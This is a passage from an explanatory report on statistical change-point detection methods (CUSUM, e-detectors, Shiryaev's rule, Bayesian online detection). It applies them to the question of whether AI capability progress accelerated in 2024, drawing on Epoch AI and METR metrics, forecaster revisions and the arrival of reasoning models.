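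Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, studied this problem for machines that gradually wear out. If the gap widens by c standard deviations with each reading, the total evidence after n readings is about c²n³/6. For large T the shortest possible delay is then about

(6 ln(T) / c²)^(1/3)

For the index, c is 0.5, and the formula gives a delay of 4.8 quarters with one false alarm in 100 readings and 5.5 quarters with one in 1,000. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds less than one quarter to the delay. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only slightly, because the evidence in the first few readings is so weak. A bigger change in slope also has a limited effect, as doubling c shortens the delay by only 37 percent. Cao and colleagues' simulations are consistent with the formula. In a system of 100 sensors, ten of which changed, the average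 delay fell from 54 readings to 13 when the slope was nine times as steep, a factor of 4.25 compared with the predicted 4.3.

An ordinary CUSUM can still detect a change of slope, but it dates the onset too late. Suppose that after a speed-up each record-setting model lies 0.2 standard deviations further above the old trend than the one before it. Without noise, the residuals would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on. With k = 0.5, the sum stays at zero for the first two models and passes 4 at the ninth, 63 weeks after the onset. An observer would date the change to the third model, 14 weeks too late. In simulations with noise, Cao and colleagues likewise found that methods designed for a sudden shift detected the change almost as fast as their own but were much worse at estimating when it began.

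Cao and colleagues advise against monitoring the gain from each reading to the next, even though a steeper slope raises the average gain immediately. Each gain contains the errors of two readings, so its variance is double that of a single reading's error. In the index, the average gain rises by 1 point, but its standard deviation is 2.8 points, so the shift is only 0.35 standard deviations and never grows. When Cao and colleagues calculated the gains in simulated aircraft-engine data, a clearly visible rise almost disappeared.

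Combining several series shortens the delay if they change at the same time and their errors are independent. The c² in the formula is then the sum of the individual series' c² values. Four equally informative series therefore shorten the delay as much as doubling c in a single series would.

### Errors in the assumptions

A figure such as 338 readings between false alarms depends on the errors being independent, normally distributed, and of known size around a known trend. Data on AI progress rarely meet all these conditions, and most violations make false alarms more frequent.

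In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3.5 should average 200 readings between false alarms, but it averages only 38 if successive errors have a correlation of 0.5. At one reading every seven weeks, that is five years instead of 27. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and apply the CUSUM to what remains, although a short series gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. Underestimating the size of the errors causes even more false alarms. If their true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the same chart gives a false alarm about every 15 readings, or every two years.

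The old trend is also uncertain. If an observer fits a line to twelve readings with independent errors and extends it over the next twelve, by the end it is typically off by about one and a half standard deviations of a single reading. This error is larger than the shift that a CUSUM with k = 0.5 is designed to catch, and it grows gradually, as a real change of slope would, so it can cause a false alarm. A lower threshold makes such alarms more likely, and a higher one only delays them because the error keeps growing.

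### E-detectors

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) proposed a family of methods that limit false alarms under weaker assumptions. They explain the idea as a betting game. A sceptic who doubts that the old pattern still holds receives one dollar before each reading and bets against the pattern. While the pattern holds, the bets are fair or unfavourable to her, so her average wealth can't exceed the amount she has received. If she raises the alarm when she has 500 dollars, she must on average have received at least 500 dollars by the time of a false alarm. False alarms are therefore at least 500 readings apart on average.

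This argument doesn't require normally distributed or independent errors. Each bet only has to be fair or unfavourable given everything that came before, for as long as nothing has changed. A very simple version uses only the signs of the residuals. If each reading is no more likely to be above the old trend than below it, whatever the earlier readings were, the sceptic can multiply her wealth by 1.5 when a reading is above the line and by 0.5 when it is below:

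M(new) = (M(old) + 1) × 1.5 or 0.5

With the eleven residuals from the CUSUM example, she has 4.8 dollars after reading 5 and 86 dollars after reading 11, when the CUSUM gave its alarm. To guarantee the same average of 338 readings between false alarms, she has to wait until she has 338 dollars. If every later reading is also above the line, she reaches that amount at reading 15, four readings (28 weeks) after the CUSUM alarm.

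Part of this extra delay comes from ignoring the size of the residuals. After a shift of one standard deviation, the signs alone provide at most 0.26 units of information per reading, about half the 0.5 units in the full residuals. Most of the remaining delay comes from the guarantee, because a threshold that is safe for every distribution the assumptions allow is usually higher than any particular distribution requires.

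Not knowing the size of a change in advance can add only a modest delay to detecting it. Shin and colleagues simulated a series of successes and failures in which the success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, with a target of 500 readings between false alarms. A CUSUM designed for exactly this change had a worst average delay of 91 readings. A standard alternative that estimates the size of the change from the data had a delay of 124. The e-detectors assumed only that the new rate would be between 51 and 99 percent, and their delays fell between these two figures, at most about a third longer than the CUSUM's. They do this by spreading the sceptic's money over bets suited to changes of different sizes. In suitable cases, their delay also grows with the logarithm of T at the same rate as Lorden's bound.

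Shin and colleagues also tested the method on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. They assumed that the team had previously lost by at least one point on average and that no game is decided by more than 80 points. With the threshold set to keep false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average, the method raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, late in James's first season back. A CUSUM-style version with the same threshold didn't raise one until February 2016.

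Some observers may want to limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, rather than control the average time between false alarms. To do this, the sceptic can receive smaller and smaller amounts that never total more than one dollar. If there is no real change, her chance of ever reaching 500 dollars is then at most 1 in 500. But she has less new money to bet if the change comes later, and Shin and colleagues note that the delay in detecting it typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

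E-detectors still need a correct description of the old pattern. If errors persist from one reading to the next, or the baseline trend is too low, bets on the signs favour the sceptic even though nothing has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the method to cases where the distribution before the change is also unknown. The observer then has to learn the old pattern from the same readings, which is difficult if the speed-up comes early in a short series.

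## How far should weak signals move a belief that the pace has changed?

A sequential rule needs a regular series of readings and outputs only an alarm or no alarm. Much of the news about AI progress comes in other forms, such as one unusually good model or a forecaster's revised dates, and no single item settles whether the pace has changed. Bayesian methods combine such evidence into a probability that it has. They require estimates of how likely a change was beforehand and how much more likely each piece of evidence is if the pace has changed than if it hasn't.

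### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

As in the CUSUM, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is with and without a change. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 percent probability that AI progress has sped up in the past year, and then sees five signals (all the figures are invented):

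| Signal | Probability if the pace has changed | Probability if it hasn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model scores well above the trend on a capability index | 40% | 20% | 2 | 18% |
| The same model beats the trend on another index | 40% | 20% | 2 | 31% |
| A well-known forecaster brings her dates forward | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Engineers report that AI has sped up their work | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 50% |
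| The computing power needed for a fixed score falls faster than before | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |

The five ratios multiply to 27, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:1, or the probability from 10 percent to 75 percent. The strongest signal alone would have raised it only to 25 percent. An observer who started at 2 percent would reach only 36 percent after the same five signals.

Signals that fail to appear also count. If a high index score has a 40 percent chance of appearing when the pace has changed and a 20 percent chance otherwise, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 60/80, or 0.75. Two missing signals of this kind would lower the final 75 percent to 63 percent. Someone who collects only striking news leaves out the missing signals and ends up too confident that the pace has changed.

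### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, both when the pace has changed and when it hasn't. In the example, the first four signals could all come from one exceptionally good model, if it beats the trend on both indices, the forecaster revises her dates because of it, and the engineers use it at work.

Suppose such a model has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the pace has changed and a 20 percent chance if it hasn't. If the model appears, each high index score has a 60 percent chance, and the forecaster's revision and the engineers' reports each have an 80 percent chance. If it doesn't appear, the chances are 10 percent for each high index score and 30 percent each for the revision and the reports. The pace of progress affects the four signals only through the model. Each signal on its own still has the ratio in the table. For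 example, the probability of a high index score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40 percent, if the pace has changed, and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20 percent, if it hasn't.

Together, the four signals are much weaker evidence than the table implies. The probability of seeing all four is 13.9 percent if the pace has changed and 4.7 percent if it hasn't, a ratio of 2.96 instead of 9. The first index score doubles the odds, but the second multiplies them by only 1.38, the forecaster's revision by 1.05 and the engineers' reports by 1.02. Adding the fall in computing power, which is assumed to be independent, brings the combined ratio to 8.9 instead of 27. The probability that the pace has changed is then just under 50 percent instead of 75 percent.

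Further signals from the same model add little evidence. At best they establish that the model is exceptional, which has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 20, so their combined ratio cannot exceed 3.

A similar limit applies to numerical measurements. If n equally informative measurements have normally distributed errors, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

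independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four measurements are worth 1.6, and no number of them is worth more than two. METR's time horizons, with their correlated errors, are subject to this limit.

### Shiryaev's rule

The calculation so far asks whether a change has happened by a given date. In a series that is still arriving, a change can begin before any new reading. Albert Shiryaev solved this problem in the early 1960s, as *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) recounts. He assumed a constant hazard rate h, the chance before looking at new data that a change begins before the next reading, and that a change is permanent once it has begun. The odds that it has already begun are then

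odds(new) = likelihood ratio × [odds(old) + h] / (1 − h)

Adding h to the odds and dividing the sum by 1 − h allows for a change since the last reading. Multiplying the result by the likelihood ratio then updates the odds as before.

The next table applies the rule to the last seven of the eleven residuals from the CUSUM example, again for a shift of one standard deviation. The likelihood ratio of a residual z is e^(z − 0.5). The three hazard rates correspond to an average of one change every 200, 50 and 10 readings. Each calculation starts from zero before the first reading.

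| Reading | Residual z | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a change, h = 0.5% | h = 2% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 4% | 16% | 54% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 6% | 21% | 63% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 4.06 | 21% | 54% | 89% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 16% | 45% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.67 | 41% | 75% | 96% |
| 11 | 1.2 | 2.01 | 59% | 86% | 98% |

If the CUSUM's likelihood ratio of 74 at reading 11 were read as odds, the probability that the pace has changed would be almost 99 percent. Shiryaev's rule also accounts for how rare changes are, so it gives 86 percent with a hazard rate of 2 percent and 59 percent with a rate of 0.5 percent.

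An observer using the rule raises the alarm when this probability reaches a chosen threshold. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that a threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, so with a threshold of 95 percent, no more than one alarm in 20 is false on average. Shiryaev proved that no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay, provided that the hazard rate is constant and the observer knows the distribution of readings before and after the change. But the guarantee depends on the observer assuming the right hazard rate. At the 95 percent threshold, an observer who assumed a rate of 10 percent would have raised the alarm at reading 10, while one who assumed 2 percent would still be waiting after reading 11.

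Small shifts take a long time to detect even with the best rule. In a simulation in *Quickest Change Detection*, the average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, and Shiryaev's probability took about 500 readings to reach the 80 percent threshold. If each reading were a record-setting model and one came out every seven weeks, that would take about 67 years.

Someone with no estimate of the hazard rate h can use the Shiryaev-Roberts variant. As h approaches zero, the odds of a change divided by h approach a number that depends only on the data. For the eleven residuals, this number is 278, so when h is very low, the odds of a change are about 278 times h. The variant raises an alarm when the number is high enough, but it doesn't give the probability that a change has occurred.

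### Bayesian online change-point detection

Shiryaev's rule requires the observer to know what readings will look like after the change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, removed this requirement and allowed for any number of changes. Their method assigns a probability to every possible run length, the number of readings since the last change. The readings within a run determine the probability of each possible next reading, called the run's predictive probability, π(r).

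When a new reading arrives, the observer updates the probability P(r) of each run length in two ways:

P(run grows from r to r + 1) ∝ P(r) × π(r) × (1 − h)

P(new run of length zero) ∝ h × the sum of P(r) × π(r) over all run lengths

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so she then divides all the results by their total to make them add up to 1. Runs that predicted the new reading well gain probability from those that predicted it badly. She assigns a share h of the probability to a change just before the next reading.

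Suppose she records whether each new flagship model beats the previous record by a wide margin, and none of the last eight did. She initially considers every frequency of wide margins equally likely. After k wide margins in a run of n models, the predictive probability that the next model beats the record by a wide margin is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/10 if the run of eight continues and 1/2 if a new run has just begun, since she has no data on it yet. With a hazard rate of 10 percent, she first assigns 90 percent to the run continuing and 10 percent to a change before the next model.

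The next model sets a record by a wide margin. The weight on the run of eight becomes 0.9 × 1/10, or 0.09, and the weight on the new run becomes 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.14, gives 64 and 36 percent. Moving 10 percent of each to yet another new run leaves 58 and 32 percent.

A second model also sets a record by a wide margin. The old run now contains one wide margin in nine models, so its predictive probability is 2/11. The run that began with the previous model contains one in one, so its predictive probability is 2/3. The products are 0.58 × 2/11 = 0.105 for the old run, 0.32 × 2/3 = 0.214 for the newer one, and 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.05 for a change between the two models. A third wide margin leads to the last column:

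| Possibility | Before the three models | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old run continues | 90% | 58% | 26% | 10% |
| Latest change came before the first of the three | 10% | 32% | 52% | 60% |
| Before the second | – | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Before the third | – | – | 10% | 8% |
| Before the next model | – | – | – | 10% |

The probability of the latest possible change always equals the hazard rate, because no reading bears on that change yet. Evidence of a change therefore appears as a growing probability of short run lengths. With a hazard rate of 2 percent, the old run would still have a probability of 42 percent after three wide margins.

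Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from an oil well, daily returns of the Dow Jones share index and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the run length dropped to zero when the average changed abruptly. They chose the hazard rates themselves, assuming an average of 250 readings between changes for both the well and the share index, and 1,000 weeks for the mines. Their method also assumes that changes are abrupt and that the values before and after are unrelated. To detect a steeper slope, the observer could fit a separate line to each run, but the newest run would have very few readings.

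### Regimes that can return

Economists often use a model in which the old pattern can return. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) illustrates this Markov-switching model with expansions and recessions. Each quarter's economic growth equals the average for the current regime plus a random error, and the probability of a switch depends only on the current regime. The calculation resembles Shiryaev's, with an added term for the chance of switching back.

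In official US data, 95 percent of expansion quarters were followed by another, so an expansion's hazard rate of ending was 5 percent a quarter. Hamilton's model estimated nearly the same rate from growth figures alone. Its estimates for each quarter, made one quarter later using only the figures published by then, closely tracked the official recession dates.

This hazard rate is based on many US recessions, but the model's estimates can still be fragile. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, applied Hamilton's original 1989 version to revised data and got estimates similar to Hamilton's only when he used the same years and particular starting values for the computation. Two other solutions fitted the data better, but neither divided the period into recessions and expansions in the usual sense.

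### A hazard rate for technology

The record of AI capability is too short to show how often its pace changes, so the main alternative is the history of other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises a study by the research group AI Impacts of 38 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers looked for single events that put a trend far ahead of its earlier path, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. They found ten events that clearly added more than 100 years of progress. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Explosives had previously taken about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. Another five events clearly added between 10 and 100 years. In 48 more cases, the earlier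 trend was too unclear for the departure from it to be remarkable.

Counting only those that clearly added more than a century of progress, these jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year and made up 1.4 percent of new data points. If a record-setting AI model appears every seven weeks, the yearly rate implies a hazard rate of about 0.013 percent per reading, roughly a hundredth of the 1.4 percent implied by the second figure. For the eleven residuals, Shiryaev's rule gives a probability of change of about 4 percent with the lower hazard rate and 81 percent with the higher one. The two rates differ so much because historical records often have only a few data points per century. It isn't clear whether calendar time or the number of new records is the better unit for a fast-moving field.

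The sample also exaggerates how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the researchers had no formal selection procedure and deliberately looked for discontinuous technologies, so the cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. Grace therefore treats 32 percent, the share of trends with at least one large jump, as at best an upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a lower rate in a separate list of 50 technologies. Twelve had big discontinuities, of which perhaps four, or 8 percent of the list, would count as large and clear by AI Impacts' standards, and even that share may be too high.

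The count also depends on the baseline trend. The steamship Great Eastern, for example, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the growth of these ships had been accelerating. When Grace assumed that the acceleration would continue, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and all the discontinuities in the warship trends disappeared.

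A jump in level is different from a faster rate of progress. Grace looked only briefly at changes in rate, and found at least one fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends. For example, the maximum intensity of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years. If each trend were followed for a century, 15 in 38 would imply a hazard rate of about half a percent a year. In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one change of rate coincided with a jump. If this pattern is real, a jump in AI capability should raise the probability of faster progress afterward, although Grace cautions that she made the comparison quickly and that it needs checking. The two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

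A defensible hazard rate for AI could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range. Reporting results for several rates, as in the table of residuals, shows how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the prior.

### How people judge evidence of change

Few people who follow AI progress calculate these probabilities explicitly. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people estimate them by intuition. In their first experiment, 40 participants watched a computer draw ten balls. The computer started with a red urn, which contained mostly red balls, but before any draw it could switch permanently to a blue urn with the opposite proportions. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

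Massey and Wu varied two features of the system. The urns contained 60, 75 or 90 percent of their main colour, so a blue ball had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9. The chance of a switch before each draw, the hazard rate, was 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent. Participants always knew both figures, so they had all the information they needed for Shiryaev's calculation, which Massey and Wu used as their standard.

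The correct response to a single blue ball depends heavily on these figures. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a hazard rate of 2 percent, a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability of a switch to 3 percent. With a ratio of 9 and a hazard rate of 20 percent, the probability should rise to 69 percent. Participants distinguished far too little between the systems. In the noisiest and most stable system, a blue ball raised their estimates by a median of 2.2 percentage points, when the correct increase was 5.6. In the clearest and least stable one, it raised them by 11.6 points, when the correct increase was 23.1. People respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it, which Massey and Wu call system neglect.

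Participants also largely ignored evidence against a change. A red ball should have lowered their estimates by a median of 2.8 points but left them almost unchanged. According to a model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the estimates, participants treated a ball with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if the ratio were about 2.1, and one with a ratio of 9 as if it were about 5.5. If people treat weak news about AI in the same way, they would treat five independent signals with a ratio of 1.5 each as having a combined ratio of about 37 instead of 7.6.

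In a second experiment, Massey and Wu tried to rule out random error as the explanation by choosing sequences for which the correct probability of a switch was nearly the same in every system. The 32 participants still overestimated the probability in noisy, stable systems and underestimated it in clear, unstable ones.

In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. The best strategy is to switch to blue once the probability that the next ball comes from the blue urn passes 50 percent. In the noisiest and most stable system, where the urn had a 2.5 percent chance of changing before each draw, students first predicted blue when this probability averaged only 11 percent. In the clearest and least stable system, they waited until it averaged 90 percent. Overall, they changed their predictions 42 percent more often than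 they should have. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports the same pattern in a later experiment.

Measurements of AI progress have large errors. If real changes of pace are also rare, observers face the kind of conditions in which Massey and Wu's participants were most inclined to see changes that hadn't happened. Observers also have less information than the participants, who knew the probability of a change in each period and the reliability of each signal.

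### Forecasts that moved in opposite directions

Two observers with different priors should revise their beliefs in the same direction if they agree on the likelihood ratio of new evidence. During 2025 and 2026, however, two prominent sets of AI forecasts appeared to move in opposite directions.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved later, from 14 October 2026 in December 2024 to 19 April 2027 by August 2025. As of late July 2026, the site's list of questions on general AI showed 23 August 2028.

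Over the same period, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought forward their forecasts for an "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In its next update, the group said its timelines had become slightly shorter still.

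The Metaculus median date may have moved later without forecasters seeing signs of slower progress. With a constant hazard rate, the expected wait stays the same until the event happens, so the median date moves one month later every month. The median was about 22 months away in December 2024, 20 in August 2025 and 25 in July 2026.

The forecasters' own probabilities support the same conclusion. In August 2025, they gave a 25 percent chance that the system would appear by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. It still hadn't appeared by late July 2026, which ruled out dates that had held more than a third of the probability. By rough interpolation, the median of the remaining distribution was in the first half of 2029. The forecasters' actual median was August 2028, so other evidence seems to have moved them towards earlier dates. A similar calculation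 from December 2024 to August 2025 gives a median in the autumn of 2027, again later than the actual one. These calculations treat the crowd as a single forecaster, although its membership changed as the number of participants rose from 1,581 to about 1,800.

The AI Futures figures also depend on the starting point. A reader pointed out in a comment under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the new dates fell between the authors' original dates and those from the previous quarter. The authors had therefore moved their dates later, then only part of the way back. The first reason they listed for the latest move was a switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which changed existing measurements as well as adding new ones.

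## Did AI capabilities leave their old trend in 2024?

The clearest candidate for a recent change in the pace of AI progress dates from 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also grew 40 percent faster from October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. A later study found faster progress on three of four metrics. Analysts still disagree about the shape of the change, its cause, how far it extends beyond mathematics and programming, and whether the metrics that show it are independent.

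### The April 2024 estimate

The public index starts in 2023 because older models have few benchmark scores. To get a longer baseline, Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021. Of the 149 models in the extended data, 17 set a record at release. The analysts used segmented regression on these records, trying 5,000 dates for a single bend and keeping the one with the smallest SSE. They then repeated the search on resampled data to find how much the results varied:

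| | Estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Adding a bend to the trend lowered BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, and the model with the bend also had the lower BIC in about 80 percent of 2,000 resampled datasets. Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC to a likelihood ratio of 5.7 in favour of a bend. Someone who had thought a bend 10 percent likely would raise that to 39 percent.

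The published figures imply that adding the bend reduces the sum of squared errors by about 42 percent, which gives an F statistic of about 10. In a long series with independent errors, a value a little over 6 would be significant, even allowing for the search for the bend's date. Under the stricter BIC3, the bend still scores better than the single line, but only narrowly (49.8 against 50.4, where lower is better). If successive errors had a correlation of 0.5, the F statistic would no longer be significant after correcting for it.

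The evidence for the old trend is weaker than the evidence for the new one. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those date from before 2023, a period for which Epoch AI advises caution. The record rose by 14.6 points in the 14 weeks between Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022, then by only 8 points in the next two years. GPT-3.5's confidence interval runs from 104 to 122. But these early models don't create the apparent speed-up, because without the initial burst the earlier rate would be lower and the contrast with the later rate greater. The analysts report that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change their conclusions.

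Later models provide a rough check on the faster rate. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 by definition. The record would have reached 157 by early June 2026 at the old rate and 163 at the new rate. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June, at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

### Eight curves on four metrics

The original analysis compared one straight line with two joined lines but didn't test a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) added a smooth curve to the comparison in April 2026, using four metrics. These included the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the natural logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon.

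They built the other two metrics themselves. One combines several mathematics tests, including MATH Level 5 and the much harder FrontierMath. The other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Both use essentially the same S-curve formula as the ECI, but apply it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

The researchers then fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data:

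| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a single breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
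| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Grows without limit as t approaches t₀ |

Reasoning models produce a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and receives a reward when its answer is correct.

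The choice of models can also affect the apparent pace. If companies release small upgrades more often, for example, a chart has more points in recent months, and a fit that gives every point equal weight will depend more on them. The researchers therefore prepared each metric in four ways:

- only models that set a record at release
- only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
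- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later models, using a method called expanding-window validation. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, measured its errors on the models that followed, then added one observation to the fitted data and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the first six months after each cut-off. They also dropped single observations, or blocks of 10 percent of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would rank first. They describe this check as approximate, not a formal test.

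The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single trend line fitted from 2023 onward would imply. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best across all three measures. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

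The study gives much better evidence that progress sped up than about the form the speed-up took. On each individual metric, several curves with a rising rate also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Six months is a short time for such curves to diverge. The researchers also chose the reasoning split after seeing both the 2024 break and the success of reasoning models. The new training methods give a good independent reason to look for a change at that time, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have had this curve among the candidates.

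WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This result is weak evidence against a general speed-up because the series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Its forecasts also used a January 2025 cut-off, when several reasoning models were already available.

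### A jump and a steeper slope

Reasoning models appeared five months after the estimated break of April 2024, and the 90 percent interval for the break ends in August, also before they appeared. They could still be the cause, because the method forced the two lines to meet and so could not represent a jump. If a series jumps and also becomes steeper, joined lines can follow it only by bending before the jump, which makes the estimated break too early.

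The two lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 show how large this effect can be. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rises by 6. The lines were 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. If extended backwards, they meet in early February 2024, seven months earlier. An estimated break in April is therefore compatible with a real change in September.

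The 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The reasoning line's steeper slope then adds almost 8 points a year to the gap between the two lines. Until about April 2025, the jump accounted for most of the gap, so an observer could reasonably have thought that progress had jumped once and would return to its old rate. By June 2026, the gap between the reasoning line and an extension of the non-reasoning line was about 18 points. The jump explains only a quarter of that, so a jump alone no longer fits the data.

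### Reasoning models as the cause

At the end of 2024, companies were releasing both reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the two can be compared directly. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December, while the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Two months later, GPT-4.5 raised the non-reasoning record to 137.6, still 5 points below o1. This is good evidence that reasoning models caused a jump in the index.

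The role of reasoning models in the steeper slope is less certain, because models without reasoning had also been improving faster. A line through the eight non-reasoning records from April 2024 to February 2025 rises by about 11 points a year, closer to the reasoning rate of 14 than to the overall non-reasoning rate of 6. The overall rate is low mainly because progress slowed after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and raised the record by only 0.3 points.

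The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch. If so, the flat year that followed was partly competitors catching up, and some of the later acceleration was a return to normal. But the record rose by only 4 points a year on average from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, a period that includes both GPT-4's large advance and the pause after it. GPT-4 can therefore explain why the change looks so abrupt, but probably not the whole difference in pace.

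The time horizon data also do not divide neatly at the first reasoning model. In the figures Epoch AI used, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes.

A broader change in training could explain both results. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, spending more computing power while a model answers, and having models produce reasoning steps. Some of these changes could have improved models that didn't reason at length. The published trends can't separate the effects of these changes, because the September 2026 analysis counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so dividing models by type from then on is the same as dividing them by date.

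### Mathematics, programming and other work

The three metrics that sped up mostly measure mathematics and programming. Computers can usually check answers in these fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Lee also points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Work in an office or laboratory often depends on other people and other tasks, its goals may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. If models improved faster only on tasks like METR's, the time horizon would show an acceleration that employers would hardly notice.

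Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that tests with mechanical scoring select for clear-cut tasks, and that forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

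This is evidence about how far benchmark trends apply to real work in 2026. It doesn't show whether performance on real work sped up in 2024. That would require comparable data from before the break, and Naam says forecasters lacked real-world data when they built their models. The WeirdML result is hard to explain by subject alone because WeirdML is a programming test, and the conditions under which a model works may matter as much as the subject.

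### Common errors in the two main measures

The ECI and METR's time horizon could both have sped up because of how they combine easier and harder tests. Their agreement is therefore not strong confirmation that capabilities accelerated, even though the two measures come from different organisations and use different units.

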